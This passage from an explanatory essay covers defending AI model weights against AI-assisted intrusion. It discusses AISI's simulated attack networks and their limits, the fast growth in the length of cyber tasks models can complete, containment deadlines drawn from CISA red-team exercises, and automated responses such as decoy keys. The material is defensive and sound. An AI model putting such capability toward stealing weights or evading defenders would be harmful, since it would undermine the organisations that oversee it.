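A well-run company would notice some of the failed attempts, but the simulation doesn't test this. AISI points out that its networks lack active defenders and defensive software, and that models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. The networks are also small, and the designers arranged their flaws into a chain, so a path always exists. At a real company, many researchers' accounts may offer no path to the weights. The attacker starts with access to the network, as in an assumed-breach exercise, but the results are better evidence that models can follow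 a long attack path than that they could steal weights from a defended company.

The trend still matters for planning. AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with 8 months in its previous estimate. At that rate, models would handle tasks nearly six times as long by the next annual exercise. This doesn't measure how fast models finish the tasks, but software can run continuously and try several routes at once.

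In CISA's 2024 report, a week passed between the defenders' first repairs and their declaration of an incident, and the testers took about two weeks to control the Windows network. A week may be tolerable against an intruder that slow, but it is far too long against one who needs 20 hours or less. A company could require containment in half the shortest time any testers have taken to reach a checkpoint, which is five and a half hours in the invented example. If testers using AI later reach the checkpoint in two hours, the limit would fall to one hour.

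People can't reliably meet a one-hour limit at 3 am, so some responses have to be automatic. Suspending a researcher's session when someone uses a decoy key, or when her account reaches its export limit for several days running, delays her by perhaps half an hour if the alarm is false. Shutting down a shared server can disrupt much more work. At the organisation in CISA's 2024 report, a shutdown would have stopped hundreds of systems. It makes sense to automate responses like suspending a session and leave server shutdowns to the engineer on call.

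Between exercises, companies can use the same models to look for weaknesses. AISI spent two weeks using several of them to search a test copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real problems. Searching a test copy is safe, but the copy won't contain the passwords that researchers have pasted into real chat channels.
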